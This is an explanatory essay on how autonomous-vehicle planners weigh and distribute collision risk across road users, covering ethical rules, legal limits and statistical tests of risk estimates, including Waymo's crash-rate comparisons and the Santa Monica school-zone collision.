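Keeping speed leads to 8 serious injuries per 100,000 encounters. Moving over leads to 16 but spreads them more evenly. With equal weights on total risk and equality, moving over scores better, so the planner would choose it even though it leads to twice as many injuries.

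Giving weight to equality can even lead a car to choose an action that benefits nobody. Suppose only a pedestrian and the car's occupant are present, with risks of 8 and 0. The average is 4 and the difference is 8, so the sum is 12. If the car raised its occupant's risk to 8 as well, the average would be 8 and the difference 0. The sum would fall to 8, making this the preferred action. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In Geisslinger and colleagues' formula, raising the safest person's risk by one unit adds $1/n$ to the average risk and subtracts $2/n$ from the average difference. To prevent levelling down in such cases, the designer must give average risk more than twice the weight of equality.

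De Moura and colleagues ran into this problem in their simulation of an unavoidable collision. Their car swerves into the opposite lane to avoid two pedestrians and finds an oncoming vehicle directly in front of it. They compared three rules, each based on expected harm $h_i$:

- The utilitarian rule minimizes the sum of all harms.
- The contractarian rule, based on Rawls, starts from the action with the most equal harms. It then reduces the largest harm as long as nobody else ends up worse off than at the start.
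- The egalitarian rule multiplies each person's harm by its squared distance from the average and minimizes the sum, $\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2\, h_i$.

All three rules ended with the car hitting a pedestrian, at 3.1 m/s under the utilitarian rule, 4 m/s under the contractarian one and 4.5 m/s under the egalitarian one. The egalitarian rule chose to speed up. These are the expected harms, in metres per second of velocity change, for that choice and for the same steering at constant speed:

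| Action | Autonomous car | First pedestrian | Oncoming vehicle | Second pedestrian | Egalitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.39 | 4.69 | 0.74 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Speed up | 0.43 | 4.91 | 0.82 | 4.60 | 46.1 |

Speeding up was worse for every road user, including a second pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. It still scored better because it made the harms more equal. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this rule had worse consequences than the other two, and suggest that a different formula might work better.

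The autonomous vehicle hit a pedestrian under all three rules, but this is weak evidence of how the rules would behave in general. At these low speeds, the fatality data did not show a clear difference between pedestrians and people in vehicles, so the researchers treated both as equally vulnerable. A velocity change of 4 m/s therefore counted the same for a pedestrian as for a driver protected by a seat belt and a car body. With a higher coefficient for pedestrians, the autonomous vehicle might have hit the oncoming vehicle instead.

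### The 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. The researchers compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the risk to the autonomous vehicle, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

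Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so the comparison covers the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The selfish and fair planners, which both consider risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The fair planner lowered the risk to others considerably more than the selfish one did, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The vehicle's own risk was about the same with both; it was slightly higher with the fair planner, but the benefit to vulnerable road users was larger than this increase. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision injures them more severely.

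The simulated collisions support this result less clearly, because the total harm to other road users was similar with the fair and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in their risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but the main evidence that the fair planner benefits others is still a reduction in estimated risk, which it was designed to reduce.

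The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths and did not react to the autonomous vehicle, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. They weighted the remaining principles equally as an example, without claiming that these weights were right. As the calculation above shows, equal weights for total risk and equality allow levelling down. A planner will seldom find an action whose only effect is to endanger the safest person, but the same weighting can decide a close choice between two ordinary paths.

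### Risk from another driver's point of view

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that even a fair planner leaves out the risk other road users perceive if it calculates every risk from the autonomous vehicle's point of view. For example, the vehicle might overtake a slower car through the driver's blind spot and then move in front of it. The autonomous vehicle may calculate that the gap is sufficient, but the other driver did not see it coming and may feel in danger.

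They distinguish two reasons why risk can differ between road users. A collision can injure one person much more than another, and road users may differ in how certain they are about what the other will do. They say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner accounts for neither. They seem to be wrong about injuries, because the planner estimates harm separately for each road user, based on mass and on whether a vehicle body protects them. But it does omit what others know about the autonomous vehicle's plans.

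The new planner calculates two costs:

$$J_{\text{own}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma(t)\, R_t^{\text{own},i}, \qquad J_{\text{others}} = \frac{w}{N}\sum_t\sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma(t)\, R_t^{i,\text{own}}$$

$R_t^{\text{own},i}$ is the risk at time $t$ of a collision with road user $i$ as the autonomous vehicle estimates it, and $R_t^{i,\text{own}}$ is the risk of the same collision from road user $i$'s point of view. $N$ is the number of other road users, $\gamma(t)$ discounts later moments and $w$ is a weight. An egoistic planner minimizes the first cost, an altruistic planner the second, and a collective planner their average.

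Tolksdorf and colleagues tested this in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest on a highway or where lanes merge. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times each with the altruistic and collective planners, assuming in turn that others were slightly, moderately or very uncertain about the vehicle's path. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the vehicle's own by 7.5% to 8.7%.

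The altruistic planner had the highest total risk cost. It put the autonomous vehicle at much greater risk, often without making others much safer than the collective planner did. Ignoring its own safety is not necessarily the best way for a vehicle to protect others, because the collisions it would otherwise have avoided usually involve somebody else too.

In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict its path well. When it assumed they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them. Across the merging scenarios, the vehicle covered an average of 94.2 metres under low assumed uncertainty and 91.6 under high, compared with 92.6 for the egoistic planner.

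The researchers set these levels of uncertainty by hand because models that estimate what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. A real car would have to infer whether a driver had noticed it. If it wrongly inferred that the driver had, it would enter the narrow gap in front of someone who did not expect it. This danger could not appear in the simulation because the simulated drivers did not react to the vehicle at all.

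It's also unclear how much the lower cost would reduce injuries. The cost adds up risks over time steps, so it is not the probability of an injury. It also depends on assumptions about what other drivers expect, and those expectations affect a collision only through the drivers' reactions. The vehicle may therefore spare another driver a fright, which has some value, without changing the probability of a crash.

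### Ranking people by social acceptability

The planners described so far give equal injuries equal weight, apart from adjustments for responsibility. Ethical Valence Theory also allows designers to rank people. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) present it in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* as a method that can accommodate different moral views. Everyone on the scene has a claim to safety, and the claim is stronger if a collision would injure them more severely. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find protecting them. A *moral profile* then determines how the car weighs its passengers against everyone else.

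The method applies only when every available action would violate a basic duty, such as not endangering people. Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Under *risk-averse altruism*, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers unless doing so puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

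In their example, the car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence. The profiles chose as follows:

| Profile | Car at 54 km/h | Car at 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, 54 km/h, every collision counts as severe. A car with the altruistic profile therefore switches to protecting its passengers and hits the pedestrian, while one with the egoistic profile switches to protecting others and hits the wall. Both results are the opposite of what someone choosing a profile by its name would expect. At the lower speed, hitting the wall or the pedestrian is below the threshold for severe injury, and both choices reverse.

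The result at 27 km/h also depends on how the researchers measure severity. They compare the threshold for a frontal collision, 7.8 m/s, with the closing speed between the two vehicles, 14.9 m/s. But the autonomous car is much heavier than the oncoming vehicle, so its own velocity would change by only about 5.1 m/s. If the software compared this change with the threshold, the collision would no longer count as severe for the car's passengers. The altruistic profile would then hit the oncoming vehicle instead of the wall, because both options spare the pedestrian equally and hitting the vehicle is slightly better for the passengers. The people in the oncoming vehicle would not affect the decision, because the profile accounts only for the person with the highest valence and the car's own passengers.

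Evans and colleagues present the method partly as a way to find out which choices the public would accept, and they do not defend a particular ranking.

### What people say they want

In surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers no matter what. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that this gives manufacturers an incentive to build planners that put passengers first. They also cite Faulhaber and colleagues' (2019) experiment with a virtual car, in which most participants made decisions that kept overall harm low.

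The Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018) collected answers to dilemmas about autonomous vehicles from people around the world. Evans and colleagues based the ranking in their example on its finding that respondents in Western societies preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. They note that cultures may differ in whether they prioritize the old or the young, so the same car might need a different ranking in another country.

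These studies provide little evidence about how to divide the risks beside the van, because participants mostly chose between known outcomes, such as one death or several. Somebody who thinks a car should kill one person to save five may still object if it exposes an uninvolved driver to a risk of 0.00006 to lower a pedestrian's risk from 0.0008 to 0.0004. Geisslinger and colleagues planned user studies of how people would weight the four principles, which would provide more relevant evidence.

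Even a clear majority of survey respondents would not settle how vehicles should divide risk. Hölzer writes that Paulo and Kirchmair think policymakers should consider both public opinion and moral theory, without treating either as decisive. One reason to be cautious about survey results is that most respondents imagine themselves as passengers or pedestrians, while the people who bear an unusually large share of the risk, such as motorcyclists, may be a small minority.

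### Legal limits and the use of mass, speed and helmets

The law already rules out some ways of weighting people. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires vehicles with autonomous driving functions to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If every option endangers human lives, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban and also forbids prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside.

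An earlier guideline from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving was more specific, banning "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". Evans and colleagues, who quote the ban, concede that it seems to exclude nearly every distinction except the type of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist. Their own example ranks people by age, so a designer could not use it under these rules. The EU's rule about people outside the vehicle also conflicts with a purely selfish planner, and probably with threshold egoism.

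These bans on weighting apply when danger to human life is unavoidable. They do not settle how a car should position itself between a lorry and a small car, where the risks are tiny and the relevant differences are between vehicles.

Mass is not a personal characteristic, and a planner needs it to estimate injuries. But using it can put people in light vehicles at a disadvantage. Suppose an autonomous car cannot avoid one of the two head-on collisions from the earlier injury example, with a car of its own mass or with the heavier van, and each vehicle carries one person. The illustrative probabilities of serious injury are:

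| Collision | Own occupant | Other driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the car | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| With the van | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

A planner that minimizes total harm would hit the car, although its driver is twice as likely to be seriously injured as the van's driver would be. If many planners did this, buyers would have a reason to choose heavier vehicles, which would make the roads more dangerous for everyone else. Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility principle counters this by discounting a heavy vehicle's risk. In this example, if nobody else bore any responsibility, the choice would reverse only if the van's driver had a responsibility above 0.4, much more than the small amount they propose for motorized road users.

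Speed raises a similar problem. Because a collision does more harm when the other driver is speeding, a planner that minimizes total harm may leave more room for a speeding driver and less for one who keeps to the limit. The planner still needs each driver's actual speed, since its injury estimates would otherwise be inaccurate, but it could give less weight to the extra risk that the speeding driver has created. Adjusting the weight for a driver's present behaviour seems easier to justify than adjusting it for who the driver is.

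Helmets raise the same problem as seat belts, because a planner that takes helmets into account may put more risk on the people who wear them. Evans and colleagues point out that the opposite policy is also objectionable, because a car that deliberately hit the motorcyclist without a helmet would seem to punish that rider for breaking the law. They suggest it may be wise to leave helmets out of the decision, even though helmets affect a rider's injuries. The software could then use an average injury curve for all motorcyclists.

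Software that leaves a characteristic out of the harm estimate can still use it elsewhere. A child on the pavement is more likely than an adult to run into the road, so the transition model can use an estimate of age to predict movement. The car would then slow down earlier near a child, without treating an injury to the child as worse than the same injury to an adult.

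## Testing whether the risk estimates are right

A planner can weigh or divide risks sensibly only if its estimates of them are roughly right. Three questions need separate tests:

- Do collisions happen as often as the software predicts?
- When a collision happens, does it injure people as badly as the software predicts?
- Does the vehicle cause less harm overall than the drivers it replaces?

Most public evidence concerns overall harm, and a good result does not answer the other two questions. Autonomous cars may injure fewer people than human drivers do by eliminating drunk driving, texting and speeding, even if their software badly underestimates the risk of driving past parked vans. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the software predicts 100 collisions, each with a 0.1 probability of serious injury, but 20 happen and half of them cause serious injury. The prediction of ten serious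 injuries is correct, although both estimates are wrong by a factor of five. Such software would give too much weight to avoiding collisions and too little to making them less severe.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

An investigator can test collision probabilities by adding up the predictions for many encounters and comparing the total with the number of collisions. In the van example, the software predicts a collision probability of 0.0006 if the car slows down, or 60 collisions in 100,000 encounters. That number would typically vary by about 8 through chance. If slowing down encouraged pedestrians to step out twice as often, there would be about 120 collisions, far too many for chance to explain.

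No company could run that test on a public street, and actual collisions are much rarer than in the example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians in 271.3 million miles (437 million km). Sorting those seven crashes by predicted probability would leave most groups with one crash or none.

The test also covers only the actions the car takes. If it slows down beside every suspicious van, nobody finds out whether the estimate of 0.0016 for keeping speed was right. Choosing the path with the lowest estimate also tends to select paths whose risk the software has underestimated. Suppose three paths are equally dangerous, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 50% too low or 50% too high. The lowest of the three estimates is then too low seven times out of eight. Over many such choices, the car would have 60% more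 collisions than the software predicted for its chosen paths, even though the estimates across all paths are right on average.

To test an injury curve separately, an investigator should use the measured impact speed, because an error in the predicted speed would otherwise look like an error in the curve. An autonomous vehicle's sensors record impact speed more directly than skid marks do. But the test needs many collisions. If the curve gives a 0.20 probability of serious injury at 30 km/h and the true value is 0.30, an investigator would need about 60 pedestrian collisions at that speed for an even chance of detecting the difference.

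US crash reports for automated vehicles are poorly suited to this test because they give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people injured. Waymo's "serious injury" category also relies on police judgement, while the curves discussed earlier predict MAIS3+ injuries.

### How many miles a test of deaths needs

Deaths are the clearest measure of harm, but they are so rare that testing takes an enormous amount of driving. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of driving $m$ miles without one is

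$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda m}.$$

Suppose the human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the US average in the early 2010s. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with the human rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

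If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. A safe fleet can easily fail the test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%.

Passing the test shows only that the fleet is unlikely to be worse than human drivers. If the fleet were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that its rate was lower than theirs at all.

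Waymo's cars have driven close to 275 million miles, but the company does not yet compare fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The national fatal crash rate would also be the wrong benchmark, since it includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. The calculation also combines all the miles as if the system had stayed the same, although Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and hardware, so the overall result could hide a dangerous recent update.

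### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so researchers can collect enough of them to study sooner. To estimate collisions from near misses, researchers need to know the ratio between the two. Suppose human drivers have one collision for every 1,000 near misses. A fleet with 2,000 near misses would have about two collisions if the same ratio applied. But if the fleet's cars brake faster, they may have only one for every 5,000, which lowers the expected number to 0.4. Some researchers instead fit a curve to the smallest recorded gaps between road users and extend it to a gap of zero, which assumes that collisions follow the same pattern as near misses.

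A definition of a near miss that requires hard braking leaves out cases where the software failed to recognise the danger and only luck prevented a collision.

When a human operator takes over, it is also uncertain what the car would have done otherwise. Early in its testing, Waymo simulated how events would have continued if its operators had not taken over. It counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 18 real and 29 simulated. Waymo expected none of them to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by a human road user. Including the simulated contacts is more honest than counting every takeover as a success. But they make up more than 60% of the total and depend on how the simulated road users behaved. If those road users yielded too readily, the count is too low.

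### Simulating dangerous cases more often

A simulation can test dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but ordinary traffic contains so few of them that most of the computing time would be wasted. *Importance sampling* solves this by generating dangerous scenes more often than they occur in reality and giving each one less weight. If scene $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ in real traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the simulation, the estimated collision probability from $N$ simulations is

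$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if scene $i$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

In the van example, the probability that a pedestrian is present and steps out is 0.002. A researcher could make this happen in half of all simulations, so each of these scenes would get a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004. If the car keeps its speed, 1,000 simulations would contain about 500 such scenes and 400 collisions. The estimated collision probability is 400 × 0.004/1,000 = 0.0016, as before. For a standard error of 10% of the estimate, the researcher needs about 150 simulations, compared with 62,000 for ordinary sampling.

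A test full of dangerous scenes can show how a car fails, but estimating how often it fails requires the weights. The 400 collisions therefore do not mean that the car crashes 40% of the time.

The result also depends on $p$. If real pedestrians stepped out ten times as often as the researcher assumed, the true probability would be 0.016, but the estimate would still be 0.0016. Running more simulations would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. The generated scenes must also include every important kind of collision. A simulation in which pedestrians only walk or run would never have produced the San Francisco crash, where another car threw the pedestrian into the taxi's lane.

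Risk estimates are also unreliable when the simulation generates a kind of crash too rarely. If the crash has a probability of 0.001 in reality but 0.00001 in the simulation, each occurrence gets a weight of 100. A test of 1,000 scenes will usually include no such crash, so the estimate will be too low. If the test does include one, the estimate will be far too high.

### Replaying real crashes with a different driver

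Researchers can also reconstruct real crashes on a computer and replace one of the drivers with the driving software. Waymo (2021) did this for fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where it operated. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the company collected information on every fatal crash there from 2008 to 2017 and left out situations its cars would not encounter. In Waymo's simulations, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

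These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the sample contains only encounters in which a human driver crashed. Suppose drivers get into a million dangerous encounters and crash at random in one out of 1,000. A researcher reconstructs the 1,000 crashes and puts an equally good driver into each. That driver crashes about once, so they "avoid" 99.9% of the crashes without being any safer. Real crashes are less random, since almost any driver would crash in some of these encounters, but part of any measured improvement comes from how researchers select the cases.

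The sample also excludes encounters that human drivers handled well but the software might not, so reconstruction can show that the software avoids some human errors, but not how many new errors it makes. For example, reconstruction couldn't reveal that a car would drive on with a person trapped underneath.

A fairer comparison also puts a model of a good human driver into the same crashes. Waymo (2022) published methods for this, including a way to estimate how quickly an attentive driver responds. Its reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), is a demanding standard in one respect, because no real person is always that attentive.

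*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses NIEON to test Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal collisions. It tests only whether the software avoids a collision once a conflict has begun, not whether it stays out of conflicts. The human driver modelled by NIEON therefore starts each conflict at the speed and position that the automated car had chosen, even if that speed was too high.

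### Crash rates on public roads

Waymo's comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers provides much stronger evidence about overall harm. The June 2026 edition covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Crashes with Waymo's cars | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
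| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury in a cyclist crash | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a motorcycle crash | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation that treats the human rates as exact, so the intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes.

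The human rates come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which matters because crash rates vary widely from place to place. For crashes with any reported injury, the human rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The weighting can also shift the benchmark over time. Waymo put the human rate for serious injuries at 0.23 per million miles in its March 2026 edition and at 0.21 three months later.

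Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so dividing crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would nearly halve the human rate and make an automated fleet look worse than it is.

In an earlier peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed 56.7 million miles and found no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash.

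The improvement varies greatly by crash type. In the June 2026 data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent than expected, but rear-end crashes were only 48% less frequent. An airbag opened in nine head-on crashes, compared with 13 expected, and chance alone could explain that difference. The overall reduction of 82% is therefore poor evidence about the risk of moving towards oncoming traffic, as in the van example.

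### Criticisms of the comparison

Hawkins (2026) reported in March that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo makes the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash data come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes.

About 32% of injury crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police, according to a national estimate that Waymo uses to raise the human crash rate. The estimate may be wrong for these cities. But without any correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments do not use the correction.

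The result for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. Waymo needs police reports to classify a crash as serious, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the number would double and the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, which is still a large improvement.

Waymo says that airbag crashes fell by a similar proportion to injury crashes, and that airbags open whether or not the car is occupied. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't mostly due to its cars sometimes driving empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.

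The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive ones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also cites a comparison of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re and covering 25 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers overall and 90% lower than those for people driving newer cars, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the gap.

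Driverless taxis may also add traffic. Waymo's cars have 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, so they reduce the total only if more than 18% of their miles replace miles that people would have driven. Waymo is therefore wrong that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. If most trips replaced walking or bus rides, crashes could increase even with a small rise in traffic.

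In a September 2026 post, Waymo claimed more than its data support when it wrote that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries. Waymo estimated that there were 841 fewer injury crashes and reasoned that each would have injured at least one person, but the true reduction in crashes could be smaller than 841. Chance variation in Waymo's own crashes alone gives a range of about 810 to 870, and without the correction for unreported crashes the estimate would be about 510.

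None of these objections makes it likely that Waymo's cars injure more people per mile than the average driver on the same streets. But the data can't show whether Waymo's risk estimates are accurate.

Crash rates also miss dangers that have not yet caused a crash. For example, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that had stopped for children to board, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo had already recalled its software in December 2025 because of similar incidents. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA later began to examine whether the fix had worked, since most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the new software.

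Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these incidents do not affect its crash rates. But having no collisions in a few incidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. If cars had passed a hypothetical 20 buses without hitting a child, the probability of a collision could still be as high as 14% per incident at 95% confidence.

### The collision in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in a situation much like the van example. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside struck a 9-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school.

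NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. The child entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to preliminary police information reported in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

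Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to less than 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. She stood up immediately and walked to the pavement. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

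Waymo reported minor injuries to NHTSA, but police said first responders examined the child and did not report any, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). The difference affects the crash statistics because Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if its own report to NHTSA alleges an injury. If a human driver had hit the child, the same collision might not have appeared as an injury crash in police records.

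The outcome cannot show whether the injury estimates are right. On the illustrative pedestrian curve, the probability of serious injury is about 0.04 at 6 mph and 0.11 at 14 mph, so a minor injury would be the likely result at either speed. The curve is also for pedestrians in general and may not fit a child.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and into how it behaved after the impact. In March the NTSB published preliminary information, which it says may change. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reported that investigators had found no evidence of speeding and were still studying how automated cars anticipate sudden movements by pedestrians.

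### What the modelled human driver can establish

Waymo does not name the model behind the 14 mph figure in its post, but the description fits NIEON. If the human and the automated car both approach at 17 mph and brake at 7 m/s² (an assumed rate), the car needs 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph, and the human needs 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which is a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

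On these assumptions, Waymo's claim means that its car began to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have. That is plausible, but the modelled human's impact speed depends heavily on reaction time. It would be about 12 mph if the human reacted a tenth of a second faster, and about 16 mph if they reacted a tenth of a second slower. Real drivers' reaction times vary, so a range of speeds would be more informative than a single number.

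The larger problem is the assumed approach speed. Suppose an attentive driver had noticed the children and double-parked cars and slowed to 12 mph (19 km/h) before the child appeared. Suppose the automated car took 0.2 seconds to start braking after that, and the human took 0.5 seconds. The automated car would then have been 5.1 metres from the point of impact when the child appeared. From 12 mph, the human would have stopped in 4.7 metres and not hit her.

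The modelled figure can support the claim that Waymo's car responded faster than a person would have from the same speed and position. NHTSA's question about caution remains open, because the figure doesn't establish that an attentive person would have been driving at that speed. In terms of the van example, the question is whether the car underestimated the chance that a child would step out or accepted too much risk.

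In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model that might help, called ReD (for "reference driver"). It is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), a paper by researchers at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. The model simulates how a careful driver updates beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says it can also represent a driver who anticipates danger and slows down before a conflict begins. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can examine the model's assumptions. But Waymo did not apply the model to Santa Monica in its announcement, and any approach speed it simulated would need to be tested against real drivers. Investigators could get more direct evidence by measuring how fast people drive past double-parked cars near that school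 during drop-off.
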